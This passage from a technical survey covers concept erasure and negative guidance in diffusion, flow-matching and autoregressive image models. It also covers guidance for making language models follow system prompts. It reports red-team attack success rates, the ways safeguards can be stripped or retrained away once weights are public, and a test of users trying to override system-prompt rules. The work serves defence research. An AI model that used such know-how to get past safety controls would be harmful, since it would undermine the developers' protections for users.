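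The factor m distinguishes this method from an ordinary negative prompt. As Koulischer and colleagues explain, m has a separate value at each position in the compressed image and takes effect only where the prediction for the user's prompt overlaps with the one for the unsafe description. A request for a landscape should therefore come out almost unchanged, and a partly unsafe picture should change only in the unsafe places. The method comes in several strengths. Researchers who later erased concepts from the weights used it as a baseline.

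### Where negative prompts fail

Koulischer and colleagues object to a constant guidance scale because it pushes hardest on images far from the unwanted concept, where no push is needed. Negative guidance without a positive prompt targets a distribution proportional to p(x)/p(n|x)^λ, where p(n|x) is the probability that image x contains the concept and λ is the guidance scale. If two images clearly lack the concept, but one has p(n|x) = 0.01 and the other 0.0001, then with λ = 1 the second gets a hundred times as much extra weight as the first, although a user who just wants no mustache has no reason to prefer it.

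The distribution that the user wants is p(x) · [1 − p(n|x)], which treats these two images almost equally. Its gradient contains the same subtraction, multiplied by

p(n|x) / [1 − p(n|x)]

This factor is about 0.01 when the concept has a probability of 1%, and 9 when it has a probability of 90%. Koulischer and colleagues estimate the probability as generation proceeds and adjust the scale to match. On Stable Diffusion, their guidance drops to zero when the negative prompt is unrelated to the picture. In a one-dimensional test, their method matched the target distribution when given the exact probability, while standard negative guidance missed it completely. They warn that standard guidance may fail less drastically in high dimensions.

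Negative prompts have a more serious weakness when someone is trying to get the forbidden content. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) calls it guidance collapse. Suppose that ε(x) = 0.2, that the negative prompt "nudity" gives ε(x, n) = 0.5, and that an attacker has found a string of odd words that also gives 0.5. The standard rule gives 0.5 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is the prediction for "nudity", so the negative prompt helps produce the content it was meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues' three-pass rule gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.2, the unconditional prediction, which favours no particular content.

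Real attacks come close to this case. Jain and colleagues measured the distance between the two predictions during generation and found that it was below 1.0 in 39% of cases for prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an automated attack, compared with 10% for harmless prompts.

The TraSCE defence uses the three-pass rule and adds a small change to the noisy image at each step. When the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt are already similar, this change pushes them closer together. This deliberately cancels the guidance, so the sampler falls back on the unconditional prediction. When the two predictions are far apart, the change has almost no effect. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as judged by automatic detectors.

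| Attack prompts | No defence | Standard negative prompt | TraSCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity (three versions) | 85–94 | 18–35 | 1–2 |
| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 95.7 | 44.4 | 16.6 |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 99.6 | 94.8 | 50.0 |

The standard negative prompt helps against nudity but is close to useless against violence, although Jain and colleagues caution that violence is hard to define and that the detector is noisy. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion let through more nudity than the negative prompt on every set of attacks, and its FID on ordinary captions was worse (28.75 against 18.33). It did better than the negative prompt on violence, where 40.4% of attacks against it succeeded.

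TraSCE changed the FID on ordinary captions very little, from 16.71 to 17.41, but using it to suppress an object can interfere a lot with other objects. When Jain and colleagues suppressed one of ten object classes, a classifier almost never recognised that object, and its average accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 55.8%.

All these methods work during sampling and leave the weights unchanged. Jain and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an operator can add or drop a forbidden concept by editing a line of text. Negative guidance can protect a hosted service, whose users can only send prompts. But anyone who downloads a model such as Stable Diffusion can empty the negative prompt or delete the code that applies it, and the model will draw the concept as before. This is a large part of the case for changing the weights instead.

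### The same formula on words

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the method to language models. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate, and these scores determine the log probabilities. Sanchez and colleagues run the model with the prompt c and without it, and combine the results for each candidate token v:

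log p̂(v) = log p(v) + s · [log p(v|c) − log p(v)] + constant

Here p(v) and p(v|c) also depend on the text written so far, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. If two tokens each have a probability of 10% with the prompt, but the first has 2% and the second 10% without it, guidance at s = 1.5 makes the first √5, or about 2.2, times as likely as the second. This is because the prompt raised the probability of the first token but not the second.

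Language models need no special training for this method. An image model must be trained with blank labels, but a language model can already continue a text whose beginning is missing. Generating text also involves no added noise, so each token follows the sharpened distribution for that token. Whole texts still don't follow the sharpened distribution over texts, because the probabilities are rescaled at every token. Krause and colleagues had already steered text by contrasting two conditional predictions from a separate, smaller model. Sanchez and colleagues instead contrast two predictions from the same model that generates the text. They work on the logits partly because these are a linear function of the last layer's activations, which makes the method close to adding a steering vector at that layer.

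Guidance with s = 1.5 improved most scores on standard tests. The largest gains came on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, a task in which the prompt matters a great deal. LLaMA-7B rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and the smallest GPT-2 rose from 32.6% to 44.6%. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, every model got slightly worse, and Sanchez and colleagues could not explain why. The LLaMA models also lost a few points on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

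As with images, a little guidance improved results but too much made them worse. A small code-writing model solved 11.0% of programming problems on the first try without guidance, 11.8% at s = 1.1 and 8.6% at s = 2. When it had a hundred tries per problem, the share solved fell from 22.0% without guidance to 20.1% at s = 1.1, presumably because guidance made the tries more alike.

Guidance doubles the computation, so the natural comparison is with an unguided model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues found no significant difference on five of nine tasks, while guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on the other two. They conclude that guidance is generally as good as doubling the model's size. This slightly overstates the result, since failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none.

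Sanchez and colleagues also tried negative prompts on a chatbot, GPT4All. Developers control a chatbot through a system prompt, which gives it instructions before the conversation starts. The default system prompt served as the negative prompt, and an edited version, for example one asking for a sad response, served as the positive prompt. This amplifies what the edit changed. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of cases at s = 3. Up to a scale of about 4, the answers stayed as relevant to the user's question as they were without guidance.

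Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models obey system prompts in harder cases, including when users try to override the instructions. They used the conversation without its system prompt as the negative prompt. They also excluded any token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one, because a large ratio between two tiny probabilities can otherwise promote nonsense. The table shows the percentage of tests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed as released and after they fine-tuned it to follow system prompts.

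| Test | As released, s = 1 | As released, s = 1.5 | Fine-tuned, s = 1 | Fine-tuned, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting examples of other tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Precise formatting instructions | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Attempts to steal or bypass a password | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Rules that the user tries to break | 62.3 | 61.8 | 85.3 | 84.7 |

On the released model, guidance helped a lot against distraction and with formatting, but not when users attacked the rules. A variant that removed only the rules from the negative prompt did little better against these attacks (63.5%). After fine-tuning, guidance added almost nothing on any test, and the fine-tuned model without guidance beat the guided original on all four. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies a mechanism for obeying system prompts that the model already has, which would explain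 why it did so little once fine-tuning had strengthened that mechanism.

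## Fine-tuning a model to erase a concept

Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 with a filter that hid images it classed as explicit. The code and weights were public, so anyone could easily remove the filter. Users can also turn off negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tried to remove a concept from the weights themselves, so that a developer could publish a model without relying on such safeguards. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses negative guidance as a training target and needs only the name of the concept.

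### Filtered data and artists' complaints

An alternative to fine-tuning is to delete the unwanted images from the training data and train a new model. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company ran a pornography classifier over LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web, and trained the model from scratch on images that scored low.

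This took a lot of computation. Gandikota and colleagues give a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours, but they cite the card for version 1, and CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists that number for version 1. The version 2 card lists 200,000 hours, though under a heading left over from version 1, so the true figure is a little uncertain. On the 256 processors the card mentions, 200,000 hours is about a month.

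The filtering also worked only partly. Gandikota and colleagues generated images from the 4,703 prompts in I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Some users complained that the filtering had made the model's images worse overall. Training is too expensive for developers to repeat it many times to find out which change in the data had which effect.

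Artists objected that a model could imitate a living painter when given a prompt such as "art in the style of" followed by the painter's name, and several sued Stability AI in January 2023. An artist can protect new work by making small changes to its pixels before posting it, which confuse models later trained on it. But these changes don't stop a published model from imitating a style it has already learned.

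### Negative guidance as a teacher

ESD aims for a model whose images follow the distribution

p(x) / p(c|x)^η

up to a constant. Here p is the original model's distribution, c is the concept to erase, and η sets the strength. Take two images that were equally likely before, one with p(c|x) = 0.9 and the other with 0.09. At η = 1, the second becomes ten times as likely as the first.

The logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, so the gradient is

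∇ log p(x) − η · ∇ log p(c|x)

Bayes' rule replaces ∇ log p(c|x) with ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x), just as in classifier-free guidance. Writing each score as a noise prediction then gives

target = ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with s = −η. If ε(x) = 0.2 and ε(x, c) = 0.5, the target at η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. At η = 3 it is −0.7.

A sampler could use this value directly, which would be negative guidance again. ESD instead trains a copy of the model to output it whenever the prompt is c. The original model stays frozen and acts as the teacher, while the copy starts from the same weights and learns. Each training step goes as follows:

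1. Give the copy the concept's name as a prompt, and let it denoise random noise part of the way, to a noisy image x.
2. Run the frozen model on x twice, with the prompt c and without it, and compute the target.
3. Run the copy on x with the prompt c, and adjust its weights so that its prediction moves closer to the target.

The frozen model can make both predictions because its developers blanked 10% of the prompts during the last stage of its training. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps on one image at a time, which takes almost no compute compared with retraining. The method uses no photographs or paintings.

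The teacher has to stay frozen because training would otherwise undo itself. If the copy reached −0.1 and then computed its own target, the formula would give 0.2 − (−0.1 − 0.2) = 0.5, which is the original prediction for the concept.

People normally run the edited model with ordinary guidance, which strengthens the erasure. If the copy still predicts 0.2 for a blank prompt, then at s = 7.5 the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05. Guidance now pushes away from the concept instead of toward it, which may be why η = 1 is often enough.

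ESD uses the same target distribution as negative guidance, which Koulischer and colleagues later criticised for pushing hardest on images unrelated to the concept. The problem is probably milder in ESD because the copy learns the target on images generated for the prompt c, and most of these show the concept, at least early in training.

### Choosing which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues train only part of the network, and the choice of part makes a large difference. The ESD-x variant changes the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, while ESD-u changes the other layers of the U-Net.

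The split was based on a comparison of two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the word was in the prompt. The self-attention layers, in which parts of the image exchange information, contributed in both cases.

ESD-x therefore suits a concept that people ask for by name. After ESD-x erases Van Gogh, prompts that name other painters give nearly the same pictures as before, whereas ESD-u also removes Van Gogh's features from other artists' styles. A wide effect is better for erasing nudity, because many I2P prompts produce nudity without mentioning it. In the benchmark's sexual category, a pair of classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images. At η = 3, ESD-x reduced this to 23% and ESD-u to 12%.

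ESD-x also affects some prompts that use different words for the erased concept. Gandikota and colleagues erased paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name in 100 prompts. It appeared in 79 of the original model's images and in 38 on average after erasure. They take this as a sign that the edit responds to meaning and not just to particular words, though it also suggests that the edit fails on a synonym about half the time.

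### Nudity, objects and painters

ESD-u at η = 1 reduced the number of I2P images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. It had little effect on ordinary pictures. On captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the FID improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suggest this is because COCO contains no nudity. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, barely changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585.

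The comparison with Safe Latent Diffusion depends on the detector. ESD-u left fewer exposed body parts than Safe Latent Diffusion, but the pair of classifiers flagged 16% of ESD-u's images as sexual at η = 1, compared with 14% for Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength and 6% at maximum strength. The abstract's description of the two methods as on par seems fair.

Raising η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to the model's ability to draw other things. The table shows how much nudity each of three settings removed, and how much less often a classifier recognised ten kinds of ordinary object in the edited models' pictures.

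| η | Nudity removed | Drop in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 removes about half of the nudity that was left, and makes the damage almost five times as large.

Whole objects were harder. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one object class erased, generated 500 images of every class with each, and checked them with an image classifier. Before erasure, the classifier recognised the requested object 78.2% of the time. Afterwards it recognised the erased object 12.6% of the time, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, to 63.2%. (TraSCE, the sampling-time defence from the previous section, left 55.8% in a test with the same starting accuracy.)

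Results vary widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Erasing "French horn" cut the share of images in which the classifier recognised one from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also cut accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" reduced accuracy on the other classes less, but the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images, compared with 73.8% before. The edited model still drew the buildings, but without the crosses. Similarly, erasing "parachute" removed the ribbed texture more than the shape. The classifier's prediction for the prompt seems to depend heavily on a few distinctive details, and ESD can lower p(c|x) by removing them.

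For styles, 13 people compared pictures with five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the pictures. The test covered four living or recent artists and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. The first column of the table gives ratings after that artist's style was erased from the model. The second gives ratings after a different artist's style was erased, so higher is better there.

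| Source of the picture | Artist erased | Another artist erased |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |

For comparison, the unedited model's imitations scored 3.21, the artist's own work 3.85, and work by a similar human artist 3.16. ESD-x did best on both counts, though even it made other artists' styles a little less convincing. The rating of 1.12 is far below the similar artist's, which may be partly because many prompts were of the kind "Art by [artist]". These prompts describe only the style, so once the style is gone, there is little to make the picture resemble the artist's work.

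### Can a user with the weights undo it?

Gandikota and colleagues claim in their abstract that ESD removes concepts permanently, so that a user cannot circumvent it even with access to the weights. In the body of the paper, they say only that users cannot *easily* circumvent it.

The claim is right in the sense that there is no filter to delete or negative prompt to empty, and someone who downloads the edited weights gets a model that behaves as in the tests above. But they can also train the model further, and ESD itself erases a concept in 1,000 small training steps. The tests all send prompts to the edited model, so they don't measure how hard it would be to restore the concept. Other researchers soon tried to restore erased concepts, and a later section reports their results.

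Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) published a similar method the same month in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, but made no such claim. They state that a user with the model's weights could put the concept back, and that even a user without the weights might find a prompt that produces it.

### Replacing a concept with a broader one

ESD specifies what the model should move away from but not what it should draw instead. In Concept Ablation, Kumari and colleagues' method, the user chooses a replacement, called the anchor, which is usually a broader concept that includes the unwanted one. For example, the anchor could be "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a famous internet pet, and "painting" for a Van Gogh.

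To erase Grumpy Cat, "Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" uses ChatGPT to write 200 prompts about cats and generates 1,000 images from them. Each training step adds noise to one of these images and runs the model on it twice, once with the original prompt, such as "a cute little cat", and once with "cat" replaced by "Grumpy Cat". The prediction for the original prompt serves as the target for the Grumpy Cat prompt. If the model predicts 0.4 for the original prompt and 0.5 for the Grumpy Cat prompt, the target is 0.4, which is much closer to 0.5 than ESD's target of −0.1.

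Kumari and colleagues derive this by trying to make the distribution of images for one prompt match that for the other. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Strictly, the target should come from a frozen copy of the network, as in ESD, but to save memory they take it from the network in training and block any update through that prediction. This works only if the predictions for "cat" stay roughly constant, so they also train on ordinary cat pictures with ordinary cat prompts.

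They also tried a simpler version, which trains the model in the usual way on mismatched pairs, such as the "Grumpy Cat" prompt with a picture of some other cat. The model learned more slowly this way and did no better, and it did worse on some characters, such as the fish Nemo. The crudest approach was to train the model to be as bad as possible at predicting noise for the concept, which gradually turned its pictures into noise and damaged related concepts.

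Concept Ablation takes about five minutes per concept. It works especially well on memorised images, which are pictures from the training data that the model reproduces almost exactly. For eight prompts known to produce such images, 60.1% of the original model's outputs were near-copies, compared with 0.3% after ablation. Training the whole U-Net worked best for these images. For objects and styles, training only the encoding of the words did as well as training cross-attention, or better, but slightly misspelling the name brought the concept back. Edits to cross-attention still worked when the name was misspelled this way.

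Here again, a different prompt can still produce the erased content. After Kumari and colleagues ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*. They could fix this by ablating the title as well, but only once someone had noticed the problem. Ablation also slightly reduced the quality of related concepts, such as pictures in the style of Monet.

### The recipe on flow-matching models

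Both methods were developed on Stable Diffusion, with its U-Net and its noise predictions. ESD's formula itself carries over to newer models without change. On the straight path that Stable Diffusion 3 uses, differences in noise are (1 − t) times differences in velocity, so the factor cancels and the target becomes

v(x) − η · [v(x, c) − v(x)]

In practice, the recipe has transferred badly. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) attributes this to the architecture of the FLUX models, which use a transformer instead of a U-Net, have an additional text encoder, and encode positions differently. The table shows some of the paper's results, in percentages, on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX built to generate images in few steps. EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX, trains a LoRA, and DVE corrects the velocity during sampling without changing the weights.

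| Method | Successful attacks for nudity | Erased object still drawn | Other objects still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69.6 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| EraseAnything | 59.8 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| DVE | 33.4 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| FlowErase-RL | 8.8 | 0.8 | 98.1 |

ESD's two numbers for objects are almost the same, so it damaged the model without singling out the object it was supposed to erase. On Stable Diffusion, the two numbers were 12.6% and 63.2%. ESD did fine on artists' styles, tying with FlowErase-RL for the best result. These numbers call for some caution because they come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and ESD may not have been tuned for the new model. The tests also ran at a guidance scale of 1, so the sampler used ESD's prediction without the amplification that ordinary guidance provides on Stable Diffusion.

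*FlowErase-RL* uses reinforcement learning on finished images instead of setting a target for each prediction. The model generates a group of images for each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To erase nudity, the score combines a nudity detector's output with how well the image matches the same prompt with the nudity removed, as measured by CLIP. That edited prompt plays much the same role as an anchor in Concept Ablation. Some batches instead use unrelated prompts and reward images that match them and stay close to reference images. The share of these batches grows while erasure is going well and shrinks when it gets worse.

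The method raised the model's CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.33 to 32.57, which is not surprising, since CLIP supplied part of the reward. The model's resistance to attacks is more impressive, although 8.8% of attacks still succeeded.

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) mention two other recent methods in *OBLIVIATE*. EraseFlow trains on whole generation runs instead of single noisy images. GEM, which is for flow-matching models, combines this with guidance from a teacher model.

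### Models that draw one token at a time

Some newer image generators are autoregressive and don't work by removing noise. They divide a picture into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predict them one after another, as a language model does with text. In November 2026, Nvidia released the weights of one with about 30 billion parameters for non-commercial research, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), a Chinese news report.

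Shakibania and colleagues carry ESD's target over to these models by using token logits in place of noise predictions:

target logits = z(x) − η · [z(x, c) − z(x)]

Here x is the part of the picture generated so far. Suppose a token has a probability of 5% without the prompt and 20% with it. At η = 1, its target probability is 5% × (5/20) = 1.25% before rescaling, so the model learns to avoid tokens that the concept makes more likely.

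A direct translation of ESD failed because it compared predictions from two different pictures. EAR, an earlier method, had the model generate one picture with the prompt and another without it, then compared the predictions. Once the pictures diverged, the difference between predictions reflected every difference between the pictures, and training on it ruined the model before it erased the concept. ESD avoids this problem on diffusion models because both of its predictions start from the same noisy image. Shakibania and colleagues get the same effect by generating one picture with the prompt and feeding its tokens to both predictions.

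They also train on every token of the picture at once, which produced visible erasure within 20 training steps, whereas training on single tokens had shown none after 40. The copy learns to match the teacher's whole distribution over tokens, because many tokens look nearly alike and training it to match only one distorts the model. On the model Liquid, matching the whole distribution gave an FID of 15.41, compared with 23.24 for matching single tokens and 14.24 for the original model.

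The table gives the percentage of Liquid's images in which a detector found the unwanted content. The nudity prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, the automated attack also used in tests of negative prompts. "Ordinary fine-tuning" trains the model to answer a prompt containing the concept with a picture made without it. This method is very close to the simpler version of Concept Ablation.

| Method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Gore | Coca-Cola branding |
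|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Negative prompt | 35.8 | 66.2 | 73.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.3 | 79.5 | 14.2 |
| Obliviate | 3.2 | 39.1 | 5.2 |

Gore was hard to erase on all three models that Shakibania and colleagues tested. On Janus-Pro, the detector still found it in 77.8% of the images after erasure, down from 94.7%. Increasing η again improved erasure but worsened image quality. On Emu3-Gen, increasing it from 1 to 2 lowered detected nudity on one benchmark from 5.0% to 2.6% but raised the FID from 15.33 to 25.62.

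The wording of the concept strongly affected how well it was erased. For Emu3-Gen, the prompt "Coca-Cola logo" reduced the brand's appearance rate to 4.1%, but a detailed description of white script on a red background left it at 91.2%. For nudity, however, a long description worked much better than a short one (4.8% against 27.8%, averaged over four benchmarks). This may be because people can ask for nudity in many ways but usually refer to a brand by one name.

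Erasing several concepts at once remains difficult. On Janus-Pro, Shakibania and colleagues merged separate edits for up to five object classes. The detector never found the erased objects when they merged one or two edits, but found them 47.6% of the time with five. They leave attacks that adapt to their method for future work.

### Released models

At least one developer, Black Forest Labs, has released weights after training of this general kind. The card for an earlier image-editing model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, describes fine-tuning that inhibits "certain behaviors and concepts". The card for a small version of its successor, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, describes several rounds of such training to stop the model from producing child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The company also filtered the training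 data, so it used both of the approaches that Gandikota and colleagues had presented as alternatives.

Shakibania and colleagues cite FLUX.2 as a sign that concept erasure has reached leading models. They may be right, but FLUX.2's developer doesn't name its technique, which could be anything from a method related to ESD to ordinary fine-tuning on harmless pictures.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports a test in which an outside firm, Cinder, attacked the models with nearly 4,000 prompts, some with photographs to alter, and people labelled the output. The fine-tuning cut the number of successful attacks by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints of the same models. The released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models.

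Like those in the ESD paper, these tests measure how the model responds to prompts. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to further training, such as with a LoRA, and says only that it expects its safeguards to make the model more resistant than others. This matters in practice for FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base, because the company recommends that model for fine-tuning and LoRA training.

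## Erasing a concept with one matrix formula

ESD needs a thousand training steps to erase a concept. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces the training with a formula. The method, UCE, computes new weights directly from the text vectors of the concepts to erase and to keep, which takes about a second. The mathematics comes from research on changing individual facts in language models.

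### Facts as entries in a matrix

A matrix W that takes in a vector k and returns v = Wk works somewhat like a lookup table, with k as the entry to look up and v as its content. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this idea to edit facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat one matrix inside a language model as a table that maps a subject, such as the Space Needle, to facts about it. Moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris would take three steps:

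1. Record the vector k that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject.
2. Search by gradient descent for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris".
3. Add a rank-one matrix to W so that Wk becomes v.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with MEMIT, which handles about a hundred times as many edits as other methods. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT only minimises a sum of squared errors. MEMIT can therefore solve for a whole batch directly, but it doesn't guarantee that any single edit will succeed completely.

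*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) adapted the approach to Stable Diffusion in a method called TIME. TIME edits the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V, which turn each token's text vector into the key and value that the image attends to. Both matrices are linear maps that take only text as input, so a given text vector produces the same key and value at every denoising step and for every image.

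TIME computes the new output directly, without a search. To make roses blue by default, it takes the vector for "roses" from two prompts, "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder adds information from the word "blue" to the second vector, so multiplying that vector by the old matrix gives the target output for the first.

The edit changes 2.2% of the model's weights in 0.4 seconds. On 104 test edits, the share of images with the new attribute rose from 10.5% to 88.1% for the edited prompt, and from 12.3% to 69.0% for related prompts. But for prompts about similar things that should have stayed the same, the share of correct images fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. When Orgad and colleagues edited the model to draw more women as software developers, it also drew more women as CEOs. TIME's only protection against this is a penalty on changing the matrix, λ‖W − W₀‖², which applies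 equally to changes in every direction.

### The objective and its solution

UCE lets the user list the concepts to protect. Let W₀ be one of the original key or value matrices. Each concept in the set E, which the user wants to edit, has a text vector cᵢ and a target output vᵢ*. Each concept in the set P, which the user wants to preserve, has a text vector cⱼ. UCE chooses the matrix W that minimises

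Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

The first sum sends the edited concepts to their targets, and the second keeps the preserved ones where they were. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σ_E (Wcᵢ − vᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + Σ_P (Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives

W = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

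The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee this by adding one preserved vector along each coordinate axis. If the only preserved vectors are these axis vectors, suitably scaled, the formula reduces to TIME's. If the preserved list covers most of the concepts the model has learned, solving for the change W − W₀ gives MEMIT's update.

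The target is normally the old matrix's output for some other text. To erase an artist, UCE uses the output for "art", much like the anchor concept in Concept Ablation. To suppress nudity, it uses the output for an empty prompt.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose W₀ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The user wants to erase (1, 0) by sending it to zero and to preserve (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1).

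The preserved vectors' products cⱼcⱼᵀ sum to a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64). Adding the erased vector's product changes the first row to (1.36, 0.48), and the inverse of the result has rows (0.82, −0.24) and (−0.24, 0.68). Because the target is zero, the first bracket of the formula contains only the preserved vectors' products. Multiplying it by the inverse gives a W with rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0, 1).

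| Vector | Desired output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), to erase | (0, 0) | (0.18, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8), to preserve | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), to preserve | (0, 1) | (0.24, 1) |

The edit leaves 18% of the erased vector in place. It also interferes with other vectors. The neighbour's first coordinate falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and even (0, 1), which is at right angles to the erased vector, gains a small component along it.

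No matrix can meet all three requirements. The vector (0.6, 0.8) equals 0.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1), so a linear map that deletes (1, 0) and keeps (0, 1) must turn (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). Least squares spreads the unavoidable error over all three vectors. Real text vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the edit preserved every axis vector exactly, the matrix couldn't change at all.

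*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for a single erased concept. If a preserved vector overlaps with the erased one, by a measure that accounts for the other listed vectors, its output must change by at least a certain fraction of the change in the erased vector's output. For (0.6, 0.8) in the example, the fraction is 0.3/0.82, or about 37%.

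### Artists, objects and professions

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on many concepts at once by erasing some of 1,000 artists and preserving the rest. The table shows how this changed the images generated from ordinary captions. LPIPS measures how different an image looks from the one the original model generates from the same noise.

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
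| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

The model tolerates about 100 erasures but is badly damaged at 500. The test's design may be partly responsible, because the preserved list shrinks as the erased list grows and is empty in the last row. The preserved list clearly matters, since with ten artists erased, UCE had to preserve at least 500 others to leave artists on neither list almost unaffected.

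These numbers measure only damage. To show erasure, Gandikota and colleagues rely on sample pictures. Later measurements of how well UCE erases Van Gogh's style vary widely. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to recognise the style and found that UCE reduced recognition from 63% to 7%. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, used a style classifier and found that it fell only from 76% to 65%.

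The evidence on objects is better. On the ten classes from the ESD tests, without a list of concepts to preserve, UCE cut recognition of the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, to 79.8%, whereas ESD reduced it to 63.2%. Recognition of churches, which ESD mostly failed to erase, fell to 8.4%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a stricter check, 7.8% of objects erased by UCE were still recognisable, mostly because golf balls were recognised 56% of the time.

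UCE can also shift a concept without removing it. The original model drew a woman for only 6% of "CEO" prompts. To balance the genders drawn for a profession whose text vector is c, UCE uses the target W₀(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the text vectors for "male" and "female". The right strengths α₁ and α₂ aren't known in advance, so UCE generates test pictures, classifies them with CLIP, adjusts the strengths and repeats. Once a profession is within 5% of the desired split, UCE adds it to the preserved list so that later edits don't disturb it.

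Across 35 professions, the average deviation from an even gender split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 means even and 1 means that every picture shows the same gender. A deviation of 0.22 corresponds to a split of 61 to 39. The average with TIME was 0.44. But the deviation for counsellors rose from 0.06 to 0.40. The wording of a prompt can also bring bias back. The model drew "a person" as male half the time, but "a successful person" as male 88% of the time.

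### Erasing what the first edit missed

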